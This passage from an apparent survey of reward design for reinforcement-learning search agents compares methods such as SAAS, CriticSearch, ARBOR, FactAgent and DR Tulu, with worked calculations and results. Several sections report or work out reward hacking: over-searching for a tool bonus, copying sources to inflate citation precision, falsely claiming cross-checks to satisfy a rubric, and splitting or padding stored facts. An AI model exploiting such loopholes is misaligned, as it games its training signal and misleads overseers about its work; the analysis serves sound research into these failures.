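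Under GRPO, this bonus may have little effect. It applies only when every correct rollout in the group has searched, so all of them receive it. Correct answers then earn 2 instead of 1, while wrong ones still earn 0, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the doubling. The bonus can only change how much correctness counts relative to other rewards, such as the one for formatting. Shi and colleagues report that their agent searches more on harder problems, but this calculation suggests that the behaviour comes mostly from other parts of the training, such as questions chosen to require web searches.

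### Charging for each search

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. Three searches raise an agent's chance of answering correctly from 0.3 to 0.5. If the penalty applies whether or not the answer is correct, searching earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average, while answering immediately earns 0.3. The agent therefore earns more by not searching, although it is wrong more often. If the penalty applies only when the answer is correct, searching earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 on average, which is more than the agent earns by answering immediately.

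More generally, let $m$ be the chance of being right from memory, $s$ the chance after $n$ searches, and $c$ the cost of each. Searching pays when

$$s - nc > m \quad \text{(always charged)} \qquad\qquad s(1-nc) > m \quad \text{(charged only on right answers)}$$

In the example, searching raises the average reward under the first rule only if the penalty per search is below 0.067. Under the second rule, the penalty can be up to 0.133. The difference matters most on hard questions. If the agent has no chance of answering correctly from memory and a 10% chance after three searches, searching gives an average reward of −0.2 under the first rule and 0.07 under the second. However, the second rule doesn't penalize searches in rollouts that fail, so an agent that is likely to be wrong has no incentive to stop searching.

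GRPO makes the first rule worse because, when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the search penalty. If four such rollouts made 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty. The agent therefore learns to search less on questions it can't yet answer, which may be the ones that need more searching. Penalizing searches only when the answer is right removes this signal.

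*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties early in training may lead an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. OTC, a related method, combines correctness and the number of tool calls in one reward. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC lowers accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. However, its tests cover mathematics with a 1.5B model, not search.

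### Separating questions that need a search

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent on an outcome reward alone. By step 50, it searched in nearly every rollout, and by the end of training about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. When they tried a fixed penalty for searching, the agent searched much less, but its accuracy fell below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The GRPO calculation above would help explain this if the penalty also applied to wrong answers.

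Their method, SAAS, varies the penalty with the question. The agent makes eight attempts at each question, four with the search engine switched off and four with it on. The results determine the charge:

| Result of the eight attempts | Label | Charge on a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least two right with search off | No search needed | 0.05 for every search |
| None right with search off, at least one right with it on | Search needed | 0.05 for each search above the minimum |
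| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

The minimum sufficient count is the smallest number of searches in any right rollout with search on:

$$N_{\min} = \min_{j\ \text{right, search on}} N_j$$

If the correct rollouts used 2, 3 and 5 searches, the minimum is 2, and their rewards are reduced by 0, 0.05 and 0.15, respectively. Unlike StepSearch's penalty for repeated documents, this penalty does not depend on what the searches returned.

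The search penalty applies only to answers with an F1 of exactly 1, which leaves a small loophole. On a question labelled as needing no search, an agent that gives the correct answer, "San Francisco", after five searches earns 0.75. If it answers "San Francisco, California" instead, its F1 is 0.8 and it earns all of that, with no penalty. The gain is only 0.05, and Tang and colleagues report no such behaviour.

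SAAS updates the labels throughout training because the agent's knowledge changes. In one run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The penalties begin only after accuracy on validation questions stops improving, so that the agent learns to use the search engine before the penalties discourage searching.

### The effect on accuracy

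The next table compares SAAS with GRPO trained only on F1. It gives averages over the seven usual question sets, with GPT-4 judging the answers:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, GRPO | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The agents made 43% to 67% fewer searches, and their average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Tang and colleagues describe this as reducing searches without compromising accuracy, which is roughly true of the averages. The 7B agent, however, lost accuracy mainly on multi-hop questions. Its accuracy fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but by at most 0.6 on any single-hop set.

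This agent averaged 0.96 searches per question on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on at least two articles. It may recall one of the facts from memory, and one search can return both articles, but the drop in accuracy suggests that it also skipped some searches it needed. The 4B agent, however, gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA while making 38% fewer searches.

The savings also depend on which agent is used as the baseline. A 7B Search-R1 agent, also trained on an outcome reward, averaged 1.25 searches in the same tests, although its accuracy was lower, at 42.9%. An outcome reward therefore doesn't always lead to as much searching as it did in the GRPO run.

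Removing parts of the method changed the 3B agent's accuracy more than its number of searches. When the penalties applied from the start, the agent averaged 0.95 searches and its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When the labels came from the original model and stayed fixed, it averaged 1.07 searches and its accuracy was 42.8%.

### Lucky rollouts and the minimum count

One lucky guess can set SAAS's minimum search count. Suppose the "Revenge" question needs two searches, but in one of four rollouts the agent finds Empire Distribution, skips the second search and guesses San Francisco. The minimum becomes 1, and each rollout that looked up the location loses 0.05. If all four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. GRPO then gives the guess an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, the same as if the guess were the only right answer.

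Wrong guesses may be too infrequent to correct this. Suppose one rollout in each group of four guesses after a single search and is right 60% of the time, while the other three search twice and are each right 90% of the time. In 44% of groups, all four are right and the guess has an advantage of +1.73. In 29%, only the guess is wrong and its advantage is −1.73. Averaged over all possible results, its advantage is about +0.26, although guessing is much less reliable than searching twice. Without the search penalty, the average would be about −0.51.

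These rates are invented, but they show when the minimum could teach the agent to search too little. The risk is highest when the agent can often guess correctly after too few searches and most of its other rollouts are already right. Using more rollouts would increase the risk, because one lucky success is enough to lower the minimum. If each rollout has a 10% chance of being right after too few searches, the chance that at least one is rises from 34% in a group of four to 81% in a group of sixteen.

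The fewest searches in any correct rollout can also keep falling during training, because an agent that has learned to search less will produce shorter correct rollouts for the next comparison. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes this point about OTC, which also compares rollouts with the correct one that used the fewest calls. Using the median count of the correct rollouts would make the standard less sensitive to a single correct guess.

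Luck can affect the labels too. On a question with two plausible answers, an agent guessing at random has a 69% chance of being right in at least two of four attempts, so SAAS would usually label the question as needing no search. Lowering the requirement from two right answers to one, which makes such mistakes more common, reduced the 3B agent's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.1%. But raising it to three or four also reduced accuracy, to 43.7% and 43.0%, which lucky guesses can't explain. The results don't show how often a guess set the minimum or the label.

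### Avoidable searches

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured unnecessary searches in rollouts from two 7B agents on four multi-hop question sets. For each search, they asked the agent to answer its own query using only its memory and the text so far. Search-R1 could have avoided 27.7% of its search steps this way, and R1-Searcher 20.2%.

The same agents also searched too little. In steps without a search, Search-R1 wrote incorrect information 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63% of the time. Some of these mistakes may be reasoning errors that a search wouldn't have fixed. The test for avoidable searches is also imperfect, because it identifies them in hindsight. Looking up a fact is sensible when the agent is unsure of it, even if its first guess was right.

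Wu and colleagues propose a reward based on how confidently the agent writes its queries. They take the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search queries, including the search tags, and call it $p_{\min}$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and } p_{\min} > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\beta$ is 0.4, and a correct answer given without searching always earns 1. This confidence is in the wording of the query, whereas IGPO uses confidence in the reference answer.

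The experiment started from a trained 3B Search-R1 agent with an average exact match of 0.303. Further training raised this to 0.309 with the ordinary reward and to 0.344 with the confidence reward. The share of avoidable searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, while the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The confidence reward therefore seems to have reduced under-searching more than over-searching.

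It didn't work for a model that hadn't yet learned to search, and that model never learned to search usefully. One possible reason is that the threshold indirectly penalizes searching. If each query has a 10% chance of containing an unlikely token, a right answer from memory always keeps its reward, while a right answer after one query keeps it 90% of the time and a right answer after four queries keeps it only 66% of the time.

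The agent can also become more confident by writing predictable queries. In the one example Wu and colleagues print, the question asks which country Sul America Esporte Clube is in. The agent copies the question almost word for word into the search box, with a confidence of 0.99, and answers correctly. Copying works for a single-hop question like this, but on a multi-hop question the agent has to write a query about something it has just discovered, which may be harder to word with high confidence.

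### Rewards for an agent that judges answers

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested what happens when a search reward no longer depends on being right. Their 7B agent doesn't answer questions. It reads a question and two long answers, may search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature, and then decides which answer is better. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{tool}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \end{cases}$$

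where $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the agent chose the right search tool and 0 if it didn't. The bonus is for choosing the tool, not for making many searches.

When Hu and colleagues gave the agent the tool bonus whether or not its verdict was correct, it searched excessively in both training and testing. They describe this as reward hacking, because the agent could still get a reward for using the right tool when its verdict was wrong. When the bonus again depended on a correct verdict, doubling its weight did not significantly change accuracy.

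When the researchers removed the tool reward and kept only the reward for the verdict, the agent stopped using its tools, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately, which they call "lazy searching". In SAAS, by contrast, an outcome reward alone had made the agent search almost every time.

The difference may come from how easy it is to be right without searching. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by chance. The training pairs also contain clues, because a language model wrote the better answer with a reference document and the worse one without. The judge may therefore learn to pick the more detailed answer without searching. A model that answers open questions is far less likely to guess correctly, so it gains more from searching.

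Even with the condition restored, the reward doesn't require the agent to use what it finds. An agent that picks a verdict at random earns 0.5 on average without searching. If it first calls the right tool but ignores the results, its average rises to 0.75.

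## Step rewards from judge models and rubrics

The formulas in the last few sections can give a sensible search a poor score, as IGPO's did with the query about Augusta Marie. They can also give a high score to a page that copies a gold document but gets the key fact wrong. A language model that reads the whole rollout might catch both mistakes. Long reports also need a judge because there is no single reference answer to compare them with.

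How much an agent can gain from a judge model's errors depends on the judge's input and on how much its verdict can change the policy update.

### A critic that sees the reference answer

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, use a frozen language model as a critic. It reads the finished rollout together with the reference answer and labels each search turn Good or Bad. With $r_t = 1$ for a Good turn and 0 for a Bad one, the turn's advantage is

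$$A^{\text{turn}}_t = \frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u}$$

or zero if every turn is Bad. The update uses 0.25 times this value plus 0.75 times the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. The turn advantages in a rollout add up to 1 however many turns are Good, so an agent can't raise the total by adding more searches that the critic approves of.

The outcome still dominates. If one of five rollouts is right and all five have the correct format, each wrong rollout has a GRPO advantage of −0.5. A Good search in a wrong rollout then gets 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, and a Bad one gets −0.375. The critic reduces the penalty for the Good search but doesn't remove it. The Good search gets a positive advantage, 0.25, only when all five rollouts fail.

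A 3B agent trained with the critic averaged 34.3% exact match on the four multi-hop sets, compared with 31.0% for the same training without it. A 7B agent averaged 38.4% with the critic and 35.3% without it. Each critic was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model the same size as its agent. Zhang and colleagues also report that a larger, 30B critic gives better average results, but their scores support this only for the 3B agent. The 7B agent's average fell from 38.4% to 37.7% with the larger critic, because it answered eight fewer Bamboogle questions correctly while improving slightly on the other three sets.

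Hiding the reference answer from the critic lowered the 7B model's average to 36.6%, which was still higher than in the run without a critic. Most of the drop came from Bamboogle, where the difference was seven of 125 questions. This is weak evidence that the critic needs the answer, which is encouraging for tasks that have no reference answer.

The researchers compared the labels with human ones on 20 rollouts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about 80% of the time, and the small Qwen critics used in training agreed less often. They argue that a simple Good-or-Bad label reduces the risk of reward hacking. This is plausible, but agreement on 20 rollouts can't show whether an agent trained against the critic learns to mislead it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns more generally that credit estimated with a model is a proxy unless it is calibrated. *Targeting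 Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the judge only to pick out a segment of the rollout, then runs fresh continuations in the environment to determine how much credit that segment gets.

### Scoring turns against principles

In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that is never given the reference answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 search rollouts, which GPT-5 and human reviewers had filtered for quality. At each turn, the judge reads the question and everything up to that point, chooses the relevant principles from a fixed list (such as correctness, relevance and consistency) and scores the turn on them. Dividing this score by the maximum possible gives $\hat{r}_t$, a number between 0 and 1.

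Their method, PPR, combines this with the exact-match reward $r_o$ as

$$r_t = \hat{r}_t + r_o - 1$$

A turn that scores 0.8 earns 0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. No turn in a failed rollout can earn a positive reward. Xu and colleagues say this prevents reward hacking and stops the agent from inflating its process score without improving its answers.

It does stop that in failed rollouts, but in successful ones every extra turn adds to the reward. If the agent has an 80% chance of being right whatever it does next, another search that scores $\hat{r}$ changes its expected reward by $\hat{r} - 0.2$, so any search scoring above 0.2 is worth making for the score alone, assuming PPO doesn't discount later rewards. The training curves for a 3B agent don't show this. Its number of valid searches rose early and then settled at one per question, which is about right for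 the single-hop questions it was trained on.

PPR's average exact match over the seven usual sets was 0.375 with the instruction-tuned 3B model and 0.400 with the 7B model, against 0.327 and 0.376 for Search-R1. When an untrained Qwen3-8B judged the steps by the same principles, the averages fell to 0.329 and 0.349, so at 7B adding step rewards from this judge gave a worse result than Search-R1.

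On a test set of search steps labelled correct or incorrect, the trained judge was right 61.3% of the time and the untrained one 59.0%, so better judgement probably isn't the main reason for the difference. But during training, the trained judge almost always returned a usable score, while the general-purpose judges did so only 70% to 90% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scored 11.6% on the same test set because it often answered the question instead of assessing the step. How the rewards are combined also matters a lot. With the same trained judge, the 3B agent averaged 0.491 on three single-hop sets using the formula above and 0.384 using raw step scores.

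### Rubrics that outlast one question

PPR's principles are fixed before training, so they can't reflect what the agent later gets wrong. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the criteria during training and keeps the ones that work.

The agent makes eight attempts at each question. An external model, Qwen3-Plus, receives the attempt with the highest F1, the runner-up and the worst, and writes up to three rubrics explaining what the better attempt did differently. Each rubric must describe search behaviour, not the content of the answer, and cover both good and bad practice. A draft rubric passes only if its scores vary across the group of attempts it came from and don't correlate negatively with F1.

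Once there are eight drafts, the external model merges them into one or two general rubrics that mention no particular question. For example, a draft about using an entity's standard name in the first query and another about confirming who a person is before looking up when they died became "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing". This rubric was later used to score 101 groups. The shared pool holds at most six rubrics, and a rubric is removed if it stops distinguishing between attempts or if its scores become negatively correlated with F1.

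ARBOR has a judge compare pairs of complete rollouts on each of two active rubrics. A rollout gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. ARBOR averages these results, subtracts the group's mean, divides negative values by four and adds 0.1 times the result to the F1 reward. It doesn't score individual turns, so training still reinforces a wasted search if the judge prefers the rollout that contains it.

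The rubrics do separate rollouts that have the same F1. For example, four failed rollouts with average judge scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 all have an F1 reward of 0, but the rubric term makes their total rewards 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.0125. After standard GRPO normalisation, their advantages are 1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. Normalisation cancels the weight of 0.1 in such a group, as it does with the small bonuses in earlier sections, so the highest-scoring rollout gets almost the same advantage as the only correct rollout in a group would.

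With an 8B model, adding the rubric term cut the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7% to 23.4%. For groups in which every answer was wrong, the share fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. These figures alone don't show that the new signal was useful, because random scores would also make the rewards differ. The correlation test can't help much here either, because F1 can't rank the rollouts in a group where they all score zero.

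Accuracy is the better test. This table averages a model judge's verdicts over four multi-hop question sets. DAPO drops groups of rollouts with identical outcomes. The two single-use versions discard their rubrics after one question. One derives them from the reference answer, and the other from comparing rollouts.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Single-use, from reference | Single-use, from rollouts | ARBOR |
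|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 |

The rubrics written from the reference answer could also give different scores to rollouts in failed groups, yet they brought no gain at 8B and a loss of 4.1 points at 14B. So ARBOR's gains depend on what its rubrics reward. The benefit of reusing rubrics is harder to isolate, because ARBOR writes no new ones for groups that are all right or all wrong. The single-use version based on rollouts presumably had nothing to score those groups with, and its weaker results may reflect that as much as the lack of a shared memory.

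Qwen3-Plus both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers. Liu and colleagues therefore regraded the answers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training. ARBOR's lead over GRPO barely changed (3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points instead of 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0). The lead in exact match was only 1.5 to 2 points, which for the 8B model is about 13 of the 725 test questions. Some of the difference between the measures may come from correct answers that exact match marks wrong because they are worded differently from the reference.

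The paper doesn't test whether agents exploit the rubrics. The second most used rubric requires cross-validation before stopping, and the judge reads the agent's reasoning, so an agent could score well by claiming there that it had cross-checked the evidence when it hadn't. The rubric would keep rewarding this claim until every rollout made it, when it would no longer separate the rollouts and would leave the pool.

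### Weights from the agent's own model

SSPO, the method in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026; not the similarly titled paper on DeSA), avoids a separate reward model. It compares how a student and a teacher process the same step. The student is the agent as it was when it searched. The teacher is a version of the same model whose prompt also contains the agent's wrong answer and about five short pieces of web evidence per question. DeepSeek-V3.2 collected this evidence beforehand, so the method still relies on a larger model to prepare its data.

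For a failed rollout with a negative advantage, the program multiplies the advantage of each step by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{P_{\text{student}}}{P_{\text{teacher}}},\ 1+\epsilon\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability of the step's whole text and $\epsilon$ caps the increase. If the evidence makes a step look more likely, its penalty shrinks. If it makes the step look less likely, the penalty grows. Right answers keep their usual advantage.

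Because the weight is never negative, it can't turn a penalty into a reward, so an agent can at most escape the penalty by producing steps to which the teacher assigns high probability. The weight also has no effect on a group with identical rewards, because the advantage it multiplies is zero. Long steps may get extreme weights. If the teacher assigns each token of a 200-token step a probability 1% higher than the student does, the weight is 0.14.

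An 8B agent trained this way on the live web scored 15.7% on BrowseComp (13.6% with plain GRPO), 49.3% on GAIA (47.3%) and 73.0% on FRAMES (69.8%). The extra scoring made each training step about 5% longer. *RELACE* (2026) also rescores the agent's own actions after the result is known and compares the scores across rollouts that passed through similar states.

In SSPO's ablations, an agent got worse when trained to imitate its teacher, which was the same model given the evidence. On 50 training questions, the model solved 46% in an average of 17.7 turns without the evidence, and 82% in 3.5 turns with it. Wu and colleagues trained an agent to match the teacher's probabilities directly. On a subset of BrowseComp, this agent made shorter searches than the GRPO agent (30.9 turns against 36.1) but scored lower (11.8% against 12.8%). The teacher could stop early because it already had the evidence,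 and the agent learned to stop early without having it. Using the teacher only to weight whole steps gave 14.5% with 37.5 turns.

### Rewarding stored facts

A program can also score the claims an agent extracts without using a model to judge them. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, an agent that can search, assert or answer. When it asserts, it writes facts from the latest search results as triples, such as "Empire Distribution, based in, San Francisco". These are added to a fact store, which replaces the older search results in the agent's context.

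After a group of rollouts, the program clusters facts that mean the same thing and estimates how often each cluster goes with a right answer. If a cluster $C$ appears in $N$ rollouts, of which $S$ are right, and $\bar{P}$ is the group's success rate, its value is

$$V(C) = \frac{S+0.5}{N+1} - \bar{P}$$

The added 0.5 and 1 pull estimates based on few rollouts towards 50%. The program adds up the values of all distinct clusters in the store and applies the tanh function, which keeps the total between −1 and 1. The reward for an assertion is the change in this total, a form of the potential-based shaping described earlier. The assertion gets 80% of this reward and the search that found the fact gets 20%. These rewards are multiplied by 0.5 and added to the GRPO advantage. Answering with an empty store sets the outcome reward to zero, even if the answer is right.

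With a 7B model, FactAgent's exact match was 51.2% over the seven sets, weighted by their size, against 48.0% for ReSearch, the best of the competing methods. Removing parts of the reward cost a lot:

| 7B agent | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.5 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Only identically worded facts merged | 52.4 | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| No credit passed back to searches | 50.6 | 38.7 | 45.4 |
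| Outcome reward only | 47.5 | 31.4 | 40.5 |

The last row overstates what step rewards add to an ordinary search agent. A Search-R1 agent, also trained on outcomes alone, scored 43.2% in the same comparison, so the fact store seems to lower the score until the agent learns to use it. The score was also sensitive to the choice of 0.5 as the weight. It was 47.8% at 0.3 and 45.2% at 0.7.

### Splitting and padding facts

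FactAgent counts each cluster once, which according to the paper prevents an agent from earning more by repeating or paraphrasing a fact. But an agent could still earn more by splitting one fact into two. For example, the results for the "Revenge" question place the company in San Francisco, California, and an agent could store the city and the state separately. If both facts are worth 0.20 and the program doesn't merge them, the total rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The strict rules for merging make this easier, because two facts stay separate if their numbers differ or only one contains a number.

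Padding with irrelevant facts depends on how the group does. The table gives the values for groups of six, the size used in training:

| Right rollouts in the group | Where the fact appears | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | Four rollouts, three of them right | +0.20 |
| 3 of 6 | One right rollout only | +0.25 |
| 3 of 6 | One wrong rollout only | −0.25 |
| 0 of 6 | All six rollouts | +0.07 |
| 0 of 6 | One rollout only | +0.25 |

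When half the rollouts are right, storing a fact that no other rollout stored gains nothing on average, because it adds as much reward in a right rollout as it loses in a wrong one. When every rollout fails, storing such a fact always adds reward. Smoothing pulls the fact's estimated success rate towards 50%, and so above the group's success rate of zero. The fewer rollouts contain the fact, the larger the bonus. Four such facts bring the total to 0.76, whatever they are about. The outcome reward gives no signal in that group, so nothing offsets the incentive to store useless facts. Subtracting a group success rate smoothed in the same way would at least shrink the bonus.

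The published checks also compare facts with each other, not with the retrieved text. The agent could therefore satisfy the rule against an empty store by writing down an answer it remembers but did not retrieve, as it could with AutoRefine's notes.

These failures are hypothetical. The paper doesn't measure splitting or padding, but its other figures suggest that neither was common. Questions averaged 2.3 to 2.7 distinct clusters across the difficulty levels of three datasets, and rollouts shortened from about 4.3 steps to 3.2 during training. On HotpotQA, the share of reference facts that the agent stored rose by nearly 40% from its starting level, which padding alone wouldn't achieve.

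### Rubrics for long reports

Training a search agent on short answers prepares it poorly for writing reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a 7B Search-R1 agent on four sets of questions that call for long, researched answers, and it averaged 14.9 out of 100. Their own 8B agent, trained for the task, averaged 65.6, and OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9. Search-R1 scored lower partly because one of the four sets grades citations, which it doesn't produce.

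DR Tulu's reward is a checklist for each question. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each rubric $k$, and with weights $w_k$ the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{judge}_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

A rubric with a negative weight describes something the report shouldn't do. For most questions, GPT-4.1 writes the first rubrics from web results, so they can include facts that neither it nor the agent had learned. During training, GPT-4.1 also reads each new group of reports with their searches and adds rubrics. Positive ones cover useful findings missing from the checklist, and negative ones cover bad habits it finds. Like ARBOR, the program keeps the rubrics on which the current reports differ most, but each of its rubrics applies to only one question, whereas ARBOR's apply to any question.

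The agent first learned from 16,000 demonstrations by GPT-5, which brought its average to 53.9. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 11.7 points, with gains on all four sets. Model judges also grade these sets, but they use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so the gains don't come only from satisfying GPT-4.1's checklist. Some could still come from habits that model judges generally favour.

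### Gaming citations

Shao and colleagues also reward citations that support the claims they are attached to. As an example of reward hacking, they describe an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision, the share of its citations that support the attached claim. A copied sentence is always supported by its source. If seven of a report's ten citations support their claims, its precision is 70%. Adding ten copied sentences, each citing its source, raises that to 85% without improving the original claims.

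They say that a negative rubric can identify and suppress such copying, but their description of the method doesn't give its frequency before or after the rubric appears. The example is therefore better evidence that copying can raise the score than of how often agents copy. One could measure this frequency by tracking the share of copied sentences during training, alongside the citation precision of the sentences the agent wrote itself.

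A negative rubric lowers the reward of reports that copy relative to reports that don't, so it works only when a group contains both. If every report in the group copies equally, they all get the same score and the program removes the rubric.

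## Controlled comparisons of outcome and step-wise rewards

Most of the step-wise methods in the last few sections beat an outcome reward in their own papers. Those results can't be combined into one ranking, because the papers differ in the corpus, the training questions, how an agent must write a search and how many searches it may make. Any of these can change a score as much as the reward does.

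The search engine alone has a large effect. In the empirical study that also tested format rewards, Jin and colleagues trained a 7B base model with the same reward and four different search engines. Average exact match was 0.430 with an exact search over E5 vectors, 0.379 with a faster, approximate search over the same vectors, 0.352 with BM25 (an older method based on matching words), and 0.241 with random passages. The agent soon stopped searching when the passages were random, and searched more and more often with BM25.

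The format of a search call also matters. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, by Zhao, Ding and colleagues, compares two formats by training an 8B Qwen3 model on an outcome reward with each. The model averaged 49.5% exact match with JSON, a structured format it already knew from earlier training, and 42.4% with Search-R1's tags.

### Credit from comparing rollouts

Zhao and colleagues removed most of these differences by training four methods with the same code, questions and corpus. Two of them are Search-R1's plain outcome reward and IGPO. The other two, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, have no separate reward for searching and assign credit to individual turns by comparing rollouts that reached the same point.

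*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO. After an ordinary group of rollouts, the program looks for moments when different rollouts were in the same state, meaning that the agent had the same information in front of it, and compares what it did next. Zhao and colleagues match states by the similarity of their text. Each action is worth the final reward, reduced by a discount factor for every action still to come. Normalising these values among the matching actions gives a step advantage $A^S$, and the program adds it to the rollout's usual advantage $A^E$:

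$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much the step comparison counts. The method needs no extra rollouts, since it only regroups the ones it has.

All rollouts start from the same question, so GiGPO can always compare their first queries. It can compare later queries only if different searches returned similar text. The discount also gives the agent a reason to search less. Suppose four rollouts end in the right answer after one, two, three and four searches. With a discount of 0.95, their first queries are worth 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, which gives step advantages of 1.36, 0.42, −0.47 and −1.32. A discount of 0.99 gives almost the same advantages, because normalisation removes the scale of the differences. Wrong answers are worth 0 however many searches they took, so GiGPO works much like a search penalty that applies only to right answers.

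Tree-GRPO, from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), creates matching states by starting new branches at random points in existing rollouts. Branches from the same point share everything before it, so any difference in their results comes from what the agent did afterwards or from luck. Each branch's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with the other branches of its tree and one with all the branches for the question.

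For example, the agent might make eight attempts at the "Revenge" question, in two trees of four attempts that each branch after the first search. In the first tree, that search finds Empire Distribution, and three branches end in the right answer. In the second, it finds nothing useful, and only one branch ends in the right answer.

| | Within its tree | Across both trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
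| First tree, right answer | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| First tree, wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Second tree, right answer | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| Second tree, wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

*TreeHCA* (2026) explains that a shared opening accumulates the contributions of all its branches. The comparisons within a tree add up to zero, so they cancel on the opening search and affect only the later turns. The comparison across trees gives the search that found Empire Distribution an average of +0.5 and the useless search −0.5. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* also shows that, under a simplifying assumption, the comparison within a tree has the same form as training on pairs of preferred and rejected steps, with a different weight on each pair.

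Both methods rely entirely on the final reward, so they don't give the agent a new bonus to collect. Like the outcome reward itself, they provide no signal when every attempt at a question fails.

### Four methods in five settings

Zhao and colleagues trained each method on the 9,000 multi-hop questions described earlier, with the repaired corpus and a limit of four turns. The table shows average exact match on 4,125 test questions, with four attempts at each:

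| Model and search format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JSON | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The outcome reward came first in three of the five settings. Its lead over IGPO in the first row is only 0.37 points, or about 15 questions, and Tree-GRPO won once, by 0.05 points. With Qwen3-8B, changing the format moved the outcome reward from first place to last. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-level credit doesn't consistently beat an outcome reward. The table supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the outcome reward is reliably better.

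Some differences between the methods remained. The outcome-reward agent was trained on exact match, while IGPO used F1 for the final answer, as in its original design. The learning rate also varied by method, because some runs would otherwise have collapsed. The comparison leaves out StepSearch, so it does not test rewards for finding gold documents or penalties for repeated results.

The largest gap in the table is on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where IGPO scored almost 16 points less than the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model's confidence is too unreliable to guide training and may only add noise. But this agent scored 43.27 on PopQA, the best of the four methods, and did badly only on the multi-hop sets, such as MuSiQue, where it scored 6.90 against 25.20 for the outcome reward. It averaged exactly 1.00 search per question. It had evidently learned to search and read the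 results, but not to search again.

IG-Search's confidence reward improved a 3B base model, which is another reason to doubt the explanation. The method compares real results with random ones, which may filter out some of the noise.

### How the agents searched

To see how training had changed the searches, Zhao and colleagues took the four Qwen3-8B agents that used JSON and ran them on 2,000 new questions with annotated evidence. At each search, they also gave the untrained model the same history and asked it for the next query. For both queries, they measured recall, the share of gold documents that the search returned, and overlap, the share of its results that earlier searches had already returned.

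| | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.98 | 63.50 | 66.08 | 59.50 |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.23 | 49.58 | 43.09 | 39.76 |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.73 | 40.00 | 43.62 | 42.55 |
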